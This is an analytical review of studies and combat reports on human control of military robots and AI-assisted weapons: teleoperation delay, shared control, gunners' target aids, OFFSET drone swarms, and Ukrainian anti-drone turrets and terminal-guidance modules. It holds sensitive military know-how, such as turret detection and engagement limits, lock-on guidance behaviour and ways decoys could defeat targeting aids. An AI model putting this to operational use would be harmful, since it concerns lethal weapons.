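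The software used a laser scanner to find openings between obstacles and picked a direction that led through one. It then combined its command with the operator's:

final command = a × operator's command + (1 − a) × software's command

Pappas and colleagues set a to 0.5, so the operator and the software had equal influence. The operator's input was a second old, but the software responded to obstacles immediately.

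| | Manual driving | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 205.1 s | 158.3 s |
| Average collisions per run | 2.8 | 0.25 |

Pappas and colleagues describe this as 30 per cent faster with 120 per cent fewer collisions. The first figure is correct if it refers to average speed, but the time taken fell by 23 per cent. The second is impossible, since a fall of 100 per cent would leave no collisions. Their averages give a fall of 91 per cent.

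Without software assistance, the operators tried to move the robot and then wait for the picture to update. They often added another command before they had seen the effect of the last one, and the robot weaved into walls even in straight corridors. The tracking model predicts this overcorrection. When the software assisted them, the operators needed to give only a general direction.

If the operator steers left of a tree and the software steers right, the average of their commands may point at the tree. Pappas and colleagues saw no sign of such conflicts, but this was an informal observation. The statistical test also treats the 12 runs as independent, although they came from three people. The improvement was large enough to be convincing for those three, but it is weaker evidence of how a newly trained soldier would do.

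Two later experiments gave less encouraging results for shared control, although they addressed a different question. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center et al., 2025) compared shared control with a system in which a robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and took over. Both systems had a 1 s command delay. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and guided a simulated robot through a forest containing pools of toxic waste. The robot could find its way to the goal, but only the participants could detect the pools.

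In this form of shared control, the operator's commands adjusted the software's route planning instead of being averaged with the software's commands. The route planner gave every patch of ground a penalty, highest for obstacles, and looked for the route with the lowest total. When the operator pushed the joystick sideways, the software lowered the penalty for a strip of ground up to 5 m to that side, and the robot changed its route. The correction stayed in effect after the operator let go of the joystick. In an earlier version it had not, and users complained of "fighting against the robot".

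Each experiment had a final sample of 20 participants. The first included bursts of distorted video. In the second, participants also had to spot animals and identify them from a list of pictures, which left less attention for driving.

| | Shared control | Switching to manual |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: average time | 283 s | 287 s |
| Experiment 1: workload score | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| Experiment 2: average time | 324 s | 335 s |
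| Experiment 2: workload score | 50.6 | 50.3 |

None of these differences was significant, and neither was the difference in exposure to the waste. Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated that the results for time, exposure and workload were about three to five times as likely if there was no difference between the two arrangements as if there was one. Preferences split almost evenly, with 11 people preferring switching in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

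These results are consistent with those of Pappas and colleagues, because the robot drove itself most of the time in both arrangements and nobody drove the whole route manually. They suggest that once software can handle ordinary driving, how an operator corrects it may matter less than designers expect. Some participants found shared control easier because of the delay, while others felt more in charge when they could take over. For a military robot, the simpler arrangement might be better if soldiers find its behaviour easier to predict.

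### Help with an arm

Remotely operated robots also open doors and handle objects. The Maniformer paper compared an arm that rigidly followed the commanded position with one whose software let it give way on contact. In 30 attempts at each task, both arms stacked blocks every time. The yielding arm also opened a door every time, while the rigid arm succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts. In representative runs, the rigid arm's peak force against the door was about 120 newtons, compared with 35 newtons for the yielding arm.

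A door handle moves in an arc that no operator can trace perfectly by hand. If the software yields to resistance, a small error produces only a small push instead of making the robot strain against the hinges. Small errors don't cause the same problem when stacking blocks, which is probably why assistance made no difference in that task.

The team also tested software that moved the robot's waist automatically. Without it, operators controlled every part of the robot with the same hand controllers, switching from one part to another. The software cut the typical time to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot from 35.7 to 26.7 s. Letting operators also steer the base and head with a headset cut it to 16.7 s. This second saving came from a better way of giving commands rather than more automation, so giving operators more ways to control the robot may help as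 much as automating more of its actions.

### A gunner with an unreliable aid

Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory (not the Chen who led the delay study) ran three simulator experiments on gunners who also had to operate a ground robot. The Army was planning a combat vehicle with a crew of three and no dedicated robot operator. An earlier workload analysis suggested that the gunner was the best person to operate the robot, but also predicted that the gunner would sometimes stop doing the main job of finding and engaging targets.

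Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, summarise the first two experiments before reporting the third. In the first, gunners found fewer targets when they also had to run a robot, and did worst when they had to steer it manually. In the second, reliable aided target recognition indicated the direction of hostile targets through vibrations on the gunners' bodies and symbols on a screen. With this aid, gunners found significantly more hostile targets, and their other work improved too. *Effects of tactile cueing on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks*, published in *Ergonomics*, also reports benefits beyond gunnery.

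However, the aid did not mark civilians, and gunners who used it noticed fewer of them. Chen and Terrence think the alerts let gunners switch between the gun and the robot more efficiently, so they spent less time looking around through the gun's view. Hostile-target scores can therefore improve even as gunners miss more of the civilians they are supposed to notice.

The third experiment made the aid unreliable. Its 24 student participants trained for about two and a half hours, then completed three 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario had ten hostile targets and ten civilians around the gunner's vehicle. Participants had to engage the targets, report the civilians, look for other people through the robot's camera and answer a spoken question every 33 s.

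Half of the gunners had an aid prone to false alarms, which signalled all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alerts. The other half had an aid prone to misses, which signalled only two of the ten hostile targets and gave no false alerts. The table shows the average share of people around the vehicle that the gunners detected.

| | Watching the robot's video | Checking images from a self-driving robot | Steering the robot |
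|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets, aid with false alarms | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Hostile targets, aid with misses | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilians, aid with false alarms | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| Civilians, aid with misses | 58% | 47% | 41% |

Gunners could have found every hostile target by following all the alerts from the aid that gave false alarms, but they missed between 22 and 45 per cent. The other aid pointed to only two targets, yet gunners found five or six on average, so they evidently did much of the searching themselves. Although the aid with false alarms signalled five times as many real targets, the average detection rate across the three robot tasks was only 66 per cent with it, compared with 55 per cent with the other aid.

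Chen and Terrence also found that the effect of each kind of error varied with participants' scores on a questionnaire about how well they could focus and switch their attention. Those with high scores found more hostile targets when the aid missed some than when it raised false alarms, apparently because the false alarms made them stop trusting the alerts. Those with low scores did better with the false alarms. They followed the alerts, and when the aid missed targets they seemed to assume that no alert meant no target. Following alerts and relying on their absence are both forms of automation bias, but they may need different remedies.

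This split was statistically significant for hostile targets and for the targets seen through the robot's camera. Chen and Terrence report it as significant for civilians too, but their test result corresponds to a probability of about 8 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. Only 12 people used each aid, so dividing them again by questionnaire score leaves very small groups, and it would be premature to choose gunners on this basis. The result is still a good reason to look at individual soldiers' behaviour as well as the average when testing an aid.

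Chen and Terrence describe both aids as 60 per cent reliable, meaning that each responded correctly 12 times out of 20. But an aid that never gave an alert would have been right 10 times out of 20, because there was no hostile target in half the cases. The aid with misses was therefore only slightly better than one that was switched off. On a road that is empty nearly all day, a switched-off aid could appear 99 per cent reliable. For a test to be useful, researchers have to report misses and false alarms separately, along with how common targets were.

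Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon suggested in a review, which Chen and Terrence cite, that an aid does more harm than good below about 70 per cent reliability. The gunner experiment used aids below that level but had no group without an aid, so it can't confirm the threshold. The threshold probably also depends on what happens after an error, since a gunner who ignores a false alarm loses a few seconds but one who fires because of it may kill somebody. The experiment counted the targets that gunners detected but not shots at civilians.

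These experiments tested help with finding targets, not with hitting them. A fire-control sight corrects the aim or times the shot after a person has chosen a target. It could improve accuracy without improving the choice of target, so a high hit rate on a firing range would be poor evidence of whether a gunner had noticed a civilian beside the target.

### Practised operators, variable links and an enemy

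These experiments often used samples too small to give precise numbers. Eight table-tennis returns in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate between about 45 and 97 per cent. The results are a safer guide to which kinds of task suffer most from delay than to how many milliseconds of delay should be the limit for a weapon.

Practice may affect performance as much as the differences researchers are trying to measure. The Maniformer team followed six operators who collected data continuously for five to seven weeks. By the end, the operators completed roughly two to four and a half times as many items per hour as at the start. Kalliokoski and colleagues gave participants up to five minutes to practise each form of control. A soldier who uses a robot every day might learn to cope with a delay that a student could not manage, or might drive so well manually that assistance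 helps little.

Laboratory experiments also tend to lose the participants who find the equipment hardest to use. Kalliokoski and colleagues excluded 12 of their 52 recruits for being unable to finish both tasks without taking off the headset. In a Maniformer test, people using virtual-reality headsets lasted about 19 minutes before discomfort, compared with about 62 minutes for people looking at a screen. The headset figure excludes two unusually short sessions. An army that measures only the operators who finish a trial may overestimate how long a typical soldier can work.

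The delay experiments all used steady delays, and an operator can get used to one of 300 ms. If the delay varies between 100 and 500 ms with the same average, the operator no longer knows whether the robot has failed to act on the last command or has not received it yet. At 2 m/s, the robot could respond anywhere along an 80 cm stretch of road. Pappas and colleagues chose a simulation partly because unpredictable wireless failures would have interfered with the comparison. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared control, but it excluded one of the main reasons a military operator would need shared control.

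All three driving studies delayed the operator's commands rather than the video. This makes little difference for steering, because the operator waits for the full loop from command to video either way. But the results are little evidence of how well people judge a scene from delayed video.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat the robot or its operator. The experimenters set the failure rate of the gunner's aid in advance, and a table-tennis ball doesn't change direction in response to the player's delay. An enemy could put out decoys until the alerts became useless, then move a real vehicle among them. Soldiers who followed every alert would waste time and ammunition on the decoys, and those who had learned to ignore the alerts would be more likely to miss the vehicle.

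## One operator and many robots in studies, trials and combat

The volunteers in the delay and gunner experiments each had at most one robot. Controlling a group is harder, partly because its size keeps changing as batteries run out, robots break down, the enemy shoots some of them, and replacements arrive.

### Watching a swarm change size

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined how changes in swarm size affect the person watching. Online volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip, and the volunteer then named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. The vanishing drone was only a way to measure how well people keep track of many moving objects, since software could often flag a real drone failure.

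Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the number staying the same or changing by two from one clip to the next. Another 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

After small changes in the number of drones between clips, volunteers tended to find a swarm easier if the number had risen than if it had fallen. For example, 12 drones would feel like less work after a clip with 10 than after a clip with 14. The direction of these small changes made little difference to how often volunteers named the right colour. After changes of eight or more, the difference in workload ratings disappeared, but volunteers were less accurate after an increase, and more accurate after a decrease, than when the number had stayed the same.

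Hunt and colleagues think effort lingers after a small reduction, while a large jump makes the operator start afresh. But habit could produce the same ratings. Someone who has just answered 5 for 14 drones may answer 5 again for 12, and reconsider only when the picture looks obviously different. The paper reports no significance tests. Hunt and colleagues originally predicted that larger jumps would push the ratings further from the no-change baseline, but the opposite happened. They still count the prediction as supported, because large jumps overrode the effects of small ones.

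They suggest that designers could use a large change in the number of robots to "shock" an operator out of leftover workload. That seems premature because large increases also made people less accurate. If the accuracy result holds up, a unit that hands an operator eight more robots at once should expect the operator to be less accurate for a while. But the volunteers only watched and gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring in practice, so an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

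Adding a second operator may not halve the workload. In a laboratory study, *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 14 pairs of students supervised eight real robots that moved two objects into place. In one arrangement, one student could only tell the robots where to carry an object, and the other could only position individual robots for the final placement. In the other, both students could do both jobs.

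The two students ran eight robots, an average of four each, but when their jobs were fixed, one did much more than the other. They differed significantly in how often they used the controls, and the one in charge of carrying lost track of the task. When they could divide the work as they liked, the difference in control use was not significant.

### Choosing tactics instead of steering

The OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme tested much larger numbers of robots outdoors. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid two industrial teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, to send robots into mock towns at military training sites. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the robots had to find and secure important targets in a mock town with about 45 buildings in an area roughly 300 m across. Most of the robots were small commercial drones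 and wheeled vehicles. Raytheon's robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the Northrop Grumman system. It cites earlier work in which one person could run 8 to 12 robots, and reports that one operator using the Northrop Grumman system ran 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

They explain the difference by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If every robot needs its own instructions, 100 robots take about 100 times as much effort as one. If the robots have to cooperate closely, effort can grow faster than their number. For example, when two robots push the corners of a box, the operator has to keep switching between them to straighten it. But if one command goes to a whole group and software divides up the work, the effort can stay nearly the same however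 large the group is. An instruction that takes 20 s to give to 40 robots takes half a second of the operator's time per robot, which is how fan-out can reach the hundreds.

Northrop Grumman's operator gave these instructions by sketching on a map with a mouse. In one opening plan, three fixed-wing aircraft first scanned an area. A minute later, quadcopters started scanning three smaller areas, and a minute after that, ground robots set off for two zones along routes the operator had drawn. The plan required nine tactics and 14 sketched elements and used every available robot. The operator also had to mark no-go zones around trees that were missing from the software's map.

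*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the Raytheon team's system. Julie Adams is a researcher at Oregon State University, not the Adams who ran the NASA tracking experiments. The team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. When the commander asked for a survey of a building, dispatcher software could pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, so the commander could start dozens of vehicles by triggering one stage of a plan. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and making minor adjustments to it.

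The commander sometimes had to select vehicles one at a time, which brought back the effort per robot that group commands had removed. In some shifts the team mixed real and simulated vehicles, and the dispatcher might assign a real drone to a task meant for a simulated one. That could have endangered people in the launch area, so one commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, and reported feeling "red lined". Adams and colleagues also quote a complaint that selecting vehicles this way was tedious and error-prone.

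### How hard the commanders worked

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that the Raytheon team's commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time. The figure comes from workload estimates made every five seconds over 12 shifts. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) crossed the threshold for overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

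The estimates came from a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, along with a microphone and a noise meter. Neural networks turned the readings into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing load. The networks came from earlier work on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the two commanders (A and B in the table) to rate their own workload.

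| Shift, November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles | Estimates showing overload | Commander's own rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 22 |
| 13th, 14:30 | A | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% | 35 |
| 16th, 10:00 | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% | 44 |
| 18th, 10:00 | B | 27 real | 2.3% | 29 |

The sensors recorded the highest share of overload during a shift when the team was sheltering from the rain in a hotel conference room and running 26 simulated vehicles. The commander's own workload ratings for that shift were the lowest of all 12 shifts. Because the two measures disagree so badly, it is hard to put much weight on the 3 per cent figure.

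The sensors also did not track looking, which was probably the largest part of the job. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual load with an average from a model, which can't show peaks. They also think stress raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical load look too high. These errors work in opposite directions, so the true share of overload could be higher or lower than reported.

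An average over 12 shifts also hides the busiest periods. On 16 November, with invited visitors watching, commander B tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted just over four minutes. It came the next day, when the network was failing and the commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to accept orders. Hardly any real vehicles had flown by then. The number of robots would have been a poor predictor of either this result or the hotel result.

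Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Their shifts are good evidence that an expert can direct a large group for up to about three hours, but weak evidence of how a soldier would perform after a short course. Northrop Grumman's operator was also an expert. Taranta and colleagues write that the operator stayed sufficiently aware of the situation, but they report no workload measurements and leave a full user study for later.

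### Who else was there, and what never launched

Northrop Grumman's operator worked with 12 or 13 other people. A commander decided what the swarm should do, and the operator turned those decisions into tactics. A health engineer looked for faults in the network and the robots. A field operations officer ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff, who set out and recovered robots and acted as safety spotters. An engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. The 174 robots work out to 12 or 13 for each person on the team, including the operator.

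The Raytheon paper describes many of the same jobs but does not give a headcount. Someone else set up the dispatcher software, a team leader passed instructions to the commander, and spotters watched for danger in the field. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so people had to keep changing batteries. Drones counted as disabled in the exercise flew back to the launch area, where a person walked among them with a Bluetooth device to revive them.

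Neither team gives a full count of failures, but the Raytheon figures are enough to calculate some minimums. On the visitors' day, 74 of the 91 real vehicles moved in the first 35 minutes and 17 did not. The commander had commanded more than 100 different vehicles only after the team added 30 simulated ones. In the last shift, which had two commanders, the team set out 140 real vehicles and later added 50 simulated ones. It used 110 vehicles in total, so at least 30 of the real ones never took part.

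On the day of the long overload, with gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, the team had planned to use 118 real vehicles, but faults in its LTE mobile network stopped nearly all of them for the first hour and a half. When the team restarted with 81, drones of one older model began falling from the sky. For several minutes the commander received no position data and could not recall the other drones of that model.

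Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots to the exercise and used at most 174 at once. The team kept some of the other 100 on standby, so they did not all fail. According to Adams and colleagues, the team set out 181 robots for the last shift. If it reached 174 during that shift, all but seven took part, which would be impressive for cheap robots.

Adams and colleagues attribute their lost connections to faults in the team's own network and to vehicles losing line of sight to its base station. They describe no jamming, yet one commander recalled position data arriving at least half a minute late while the team went on assigning tasks: "We were flying blind." A drone moving at 5 m/s covers 150 m in half a minute, which is about half the width of the town. Position data that old may be good enough for sending a group to search a district, but not for judging a target.

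Northrop Grumman's robots could relay messages to one another, so not every robot needed a direct connection to a base station. But the software that turned the operator's sketches into orders ran in one place. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that if that software failed, nobody could command the swarm, and they planned to move it onto the robots.

### Counting a combat crew

A ratio reported from combat should also account for the whole crew and the number of drones in the air at once. Suppose a unit reports that three operators flew 25 drones, or about eight each. If one more person planned the mission, two launched the drones and one repaired them, the crew was seven and the ratio falls to between three and four drones per person. If the drones flew in five separate waves of five, the seven people had at most five drones in the air at once.

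Some of the OFFSET jobs would disappear in a war. An army would probably not post safety spotters around an enemy town, and nobody would have to recover drones that explode on their targets. But someone would have to prepare a replacement for every drone used, handle explosives, and move the launch site before the enemy finds it. Software that replaces four pilots does little to help a unit short of soldiers if the extra drones need four more people to carry and prepare them.

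What the drones were doing also matters. When ten drones follow a leader along a route and then wait for separate orders, the operator steers only the leader during the trip. If each drone then goes after a different target, the operator has ten decisions to make. A report that gives only the numbers of drones and operators does not distinguish between these cases.

### Movement and judgement

OFFSET's organisers represented enemies, civilians, bombs and building names with printed tags, similar to QR codes. The software looked up what each tag stood for, so the robots did not have to recognise people. The Raytheon team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles kept losing contact. At Fort Campbell its commanders worked from icons on a map. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software recognising real objects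 might make more mistakes, which could add to the commander's workload.

In one Northrop Grumman run with 100 robots, the swarm found about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Many of the tags were harmless, but someone would have to check real objects to know that. If a person spent ten seconds on each, checking them all would take 100 minutes. One command can send 40 robots to scan a district, but a person has to judge each figure in a doorway separately. The operator's effort per robot falls as the group grows, but the effort per target stays the same, and a larger group finds more targets.

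The Northrop Grumman team mostly did reconnaissance, so the record of 174 robots is mainly for moving and searching. The team's ground robots could not locate themselves accurately enough to enter buildings reliably, and the same errors often caused attempts to engage the mock enemies to fail.

The Raytheon team tried to disable targets, which meant bringing a robot within Bluetooth range, and some targets needed several robots at once. One commander described pushing ground vehicles "into just the right position". In the last shift, commander B sent five drones against a fortified target, but only one took off. B had 140 real vehicles set out and a second commander to help, but was still working on that target when the shift ended.

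## Assisted aiming in combat use in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software has to pick out real drones and vehicles, whereas the OFFSET robots looked for printed tags in a mock town. Some of the drones are flying at the software's operators. The two uses of assisted aiming that stand out are gun turrets that shoot at drones and terminal guidance for FPV drones.

### A turret with one button

On 9 May 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that more than ten military units were using a compact turret against drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*, software detects an enemy drone, tracks it and calculates its flight path, and the operator presses a button to confirm the engagement. The ministry presents the turret mainly as a defence against drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot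 stop. Soldiers from the 20th Unmanned Systems Brigade, known as K-2, were the first to use it in combat, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026).

The ministry did not name the manufacturer, describing it only as a participant in Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation cluster, and press reports differed. Army Technology credited Brave1 itself, while Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian military now equipped with AI-enabled C-UAS turret* named UFORCE. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered “Khyzhak” Turret to Counter Fiber-Optic Drones on Front Line* identified the turret as the Khyzhak, or Predator. In December 2025 UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, had named UGV Robotics as the Predator's developer.

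UGV Robotics probably developed the Predator turret and UFORCE now markets it. InVenture lists the Predator among UFORCE's products and names UGV Robotics as its developer, and The Next Web reports that nine Ukrainian defence companies merged to form UFORCE. Crediting Brave1 looks like a misreading of the ministry's wording. Army Technology says the ministry approved the Predator for service in July 2025, but Espreso's *From helicopters to robot boats* (2025) gives July 2024.

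The ministry has not published how long operators have to approve a shot, but the turret's specifications allow a rough estimate. Its 7.62 mm machine gun has an effective range of up to 800 m. This estimate assumes that an FPV drone approaches at 100 km/h, that the software needs 5 s to detect it and aim, and that the crew wants to destroy it before it comes within 200 m. If the software starts at 800 m, about 17 s remain for the approval and all the shooting. If it starts at 400 m, only about 2 s remain, which is barely enough time to look at the screen. The time available to the operator therefore depends largely on the distance at which the software reliably detects a small drone.

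The cameras may limit that distance in practice. Espreso reports that the Predator searches with a thermal camera that has a 48-degree field of view, and aims with a narrower one. Without radar or another sensor to locate targets, the turret has to keep turning, at an estimated 10 degrees per second. A full turn would take 36 s, and any one direction would be out of view for 31 s. A drone flying at 100 km/h could cross the gun's whole range in that time. Soldiers can reduce the problem by pointing the turret where they expect drones to come from, or by using several turrets.

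Claims about ammunition also look optimistic. The Predator carries 700 rounds, which UGV Robotics says could "theoretically" stop more than 100 FPV drones, or about seven rounds per drone. UNITED24 Media, relaying the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, expects crews to use more in combat. In a video from June 2026, the Russian Kalitka turret fired 37 rounds to bring down one Ukrainian drone, according to Lenta.ru's *Киев установил Sky Sentinel против «Гераней»* (2026). At that rate, 700 rounds would stop 18 drones. One video of a different gun cannot establish how many rounds the Predator needs, but it shows how much the manufacturer's estimate depends on the assumed number of rounds per drone.

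The ministry's announcement did not include the hit rate, the false alarm rate or the number of turrets. "More than ten units" could mean a dozen turrets or several hundred, since a unit may have more than one. Brave1 released footage that it said came from combat missions by K-2, but a clip of a successful shot doesn't show how many others failed.

Developers can publish error rates without revealing how a system works. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. For the turret, it would also help to know how often operators refuse an engagement the software proposes. If they almost never refuse, the software may be very accurate, or the operators may be approving engagements without checking.

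### Turrets reported to fire by themselves

Sky Sentinel is a larger Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, meant to shoot down attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed and its Russian versions, the Geran. Kabachynskyi wrote in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* (May 2025) that soldiers position the turret and feed it radar data, after which it detects, tracks and fires "all on its own". UNITED24 Media published the article while the fundraising platform was collecting money for the turret. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also describes a system that detects, tracks and engages drones autonomously.

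Other descriptions give the operator a larger role. 24h's *Tiết lộ siêu vũ khí mới của Ukraine*, a Vietnamese report based on UNITED24 Media's coverage, describes an operator who mainly supervises while the turret aims. In October 2026 a Ukrainian brigade showed a vehicle-mounted version with a monitor and control panel inside the vehicle, according to Vesti.bg's *„Небесен страж“ на колела*.

An operator with a control panel might authorise each shot, watch and veto shots, or do no more than switch the turret on when radar shows an attack. Journalists' use of "autonomous" doesn't distinguish these roles, because Army Technology also applies the term to the Predator, whose operator has to confirm each engagement. Sky Sentinel can probably fire without approval, but it is unclear how often Ukrainian crews let it do so.

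Ukraine had more than 12 Sky Sentinel turrets in Kyiv by early October 2026 and planned eight more for the surrounding region, according to РБК-Украина's *В Киеве работает более 12 турелей Sky Sentinel*. On 5 October the Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5. The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* reports his statement but does not give the number of drones shot down.

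In Infobae's *Ucrania incorpora armas robóticas con Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), Ihnat admits that he had been very sceptical of the turret. He says it works at slightly over a kilometre when conditions are favourable and the drone approaches from a suitable angle, but is no panacea. Fighter aircraft remained the main defence against jet-powered drones.

Aiming is well suited to software. If a bullet takes one second to reach a drone flying at 300 km/h, the gun has to point 83 m ahead of it. A soldier quoted in LB.ua's *Зенітно-кулеметний батальйон на Сумщині отримав партію роботизованих турелей. Що про них відомо* (2026) says the turret calculates this lead in a fraction of a second, to within a metre, which he considers practically impossible for a person. Ukraine's General Staff, which released his comments, claimed the turret was highly effective, but it based that claim on a training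 exercise.

Accurate aiming calculations are useless if the gun's mount is loose. The developers told Kabachynskyi that a millimetre of slack in the mechanism could cause an error of several dozen metres at range. This is plausible only if the slack is close to the axis the gun turns on. A millimetre of movement shifts the aim at 1 km by 25 m if it is 4 cm from the axis, but by 2 m if it is 50 cm away. Either error could make the gun miss a drone. The developers expected slack to be harder to control in mass production than in single prototypes.

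Few combat results have been published. Kabachynskyi reports that one prototype shot down four Shaheds, but not how many it fired at. According to 24h, the commander of an air defence unit later told Business Insider that the system had destroyed six Shaheds in six engagements. That record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 per cent. If an engagement is counted only once the gun opens fire, the record also leaves out every drone that passed within range without the turret detecting it.

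According to 24h, Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day. A few confirmed successes show that the turret can work, but there are too few to judge how much it helps defend a city. The developers estimate that protecting a city takes 10 to 30 turrets. Thirty turrets with a range of 1 km cover at most 94 square kilometres, about a ninth of Kyiv. They can protect bridges and power stations, but not most of the city.

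UNITED24 (2026), the fundraising platform itself, says the turrets can detect targets in difficult weather, but the US Army paper lists adverse weather as a weakness. The Army's assessment is more convincing because fog and rain interfere with cameras and laser rangefinders.

*Украинскую зенитную турель по цене танка Т-64 сожгли дешевым дроном* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, claims that a fibre-optic drone costing about $1,000 flew into a Sky Sentinel turret costing about $150,000 near Kharkiv without meeting any resistance. The newspaper concludes that the turret's electronic "eyes" and "brain" failed, but a turret that was switched off, out of ammunition or disconnected from its radar would have looked the same on video. The claim comes from a party to the war and remains unverified. A small, low-flying drone is harder to detect than a Shahed, so success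 against Shaheds is poor evidence that the turret can stop small drones.

### Why drones are treated differently from people

The obvious reason to let a turret fire without approval is the speed of its targets. Sky Sentinel's developers claim it can handle drones flying at up to 800 km/h. A drone at that speed crosses the last kilometre in 4.5 s and moves 222 m if an operator takes one second to approve the shot. Air defence units say they have seconds to react to jet-powered drones, compared with minutes for propeller-driven ones, according to Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*.

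But the need to fire quickly does not by itself rule out human approval. If radar detects the drone well before it comes within range of the gun, an operator could approve the target then and let the turret time the shot, so approval would not delay firing. This would not work for a drone that appears suddenly, or for an attack with more drones than the operator can assess.

A stronger reason is that an attack drone has nobody on board, cannot surrender and cannot be a civilian. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so a large, fast object approaching Kyiv at low altitude is unlikely to be an airliner. The developers say the software has to distinguish a Shahed from a bird, which is much easier than distinguishing a soldier from a farmer. If it shoots at a bird, the main loss is usually ammunition.

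Armed forces also have decades of experience with automatic guns like this. The US Navy's Phalanx, which went into production in 1978, can detect, assess, track and attack targets by itself. Most of the systems in SIPRI's survey that could attack targets by themselves had similar uses. Sky Sentinel uses the same approach with a much cheaper gun, placed in a city.

Shooting at a drone over a city can harm people even though no one is on board, because stray bullets and damaged drones carrying explosives fall to the ground. A turret also needs to avoid hitting Ukraine's own F-16s and interceptor drones, which hunt the same targets. Commanders can limit these risks by choosing where the gun may point and when it may fire, but they must do so before the attack.

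Small friendly and enemy drones are harder to tell apart near the front, because both sides fly them in the same airspace and they can look alike. CSIS quotes the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces as saying that Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones, which shows how hard it is to target only enemy drones. A turret that shot at every small drone would probably destroy some of its own army's. This is a practical reason for the Predator's approval button, though the ministry does not explain why the turret has one.

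The Predator can also aim at the ground. Unmanned Airspace says that its software recognises and tracks ground targets as well as drones, and InVenture also lists surface targets, which would include vehicles such as boats. Software that keeps a gun on a drone can also keep it on a person, who moves far more slowly. Software can also recognise a human shape, but this does not establish whether the person is a legitimate target. Even if an army trusts a turret to fire at drones by itself, it therefore has little evidence that it could trust it to fire at people. A software setting or a rule may be the only thing that limits such a turret to drones.

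### Handing over the last stretch

In terminal guidance, the assisted aiming runs on the munition itself. CSIS describes VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target comes into view, checks it in an enlarged section of the video and switches on the lock. The drone then descends towards the selected point without further input.

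A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works similarly and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps adjusting the target's outline.

The software only follows the marked part of the picture, so it locks equally well onto a tank, a decoy or an ambulance. If a truck drives behind trees or passes a similar truck, the software might lose it or continue towards the wrong one. CSIS says Ukrainian systems have difficulty tracking fast or camouflaged targets, but gives no figure for how often they lose a lock.

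Some systems also help the operator find the target. ZIR, another Ukrainian module, marks objects in categories that include infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks. Its manufacturer claims that it can lock on from 1 km away and hit within about 90 cm. CSIS gives conflicting assessments of such software. It says in its key findings that AI counters decoys and camouflage, but in its section on target recognition it lists decoys among the things that still confuse both software and people.

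After the software takes over, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small adjustments while the radio link works, for example to steer towards a tank's thinner armour. CSIS does not describe an abort command, but a pilot who can still adjust the course might be able to make the drone miss. Once the link drops, the drone continues to the target and the operator cannot call it off.

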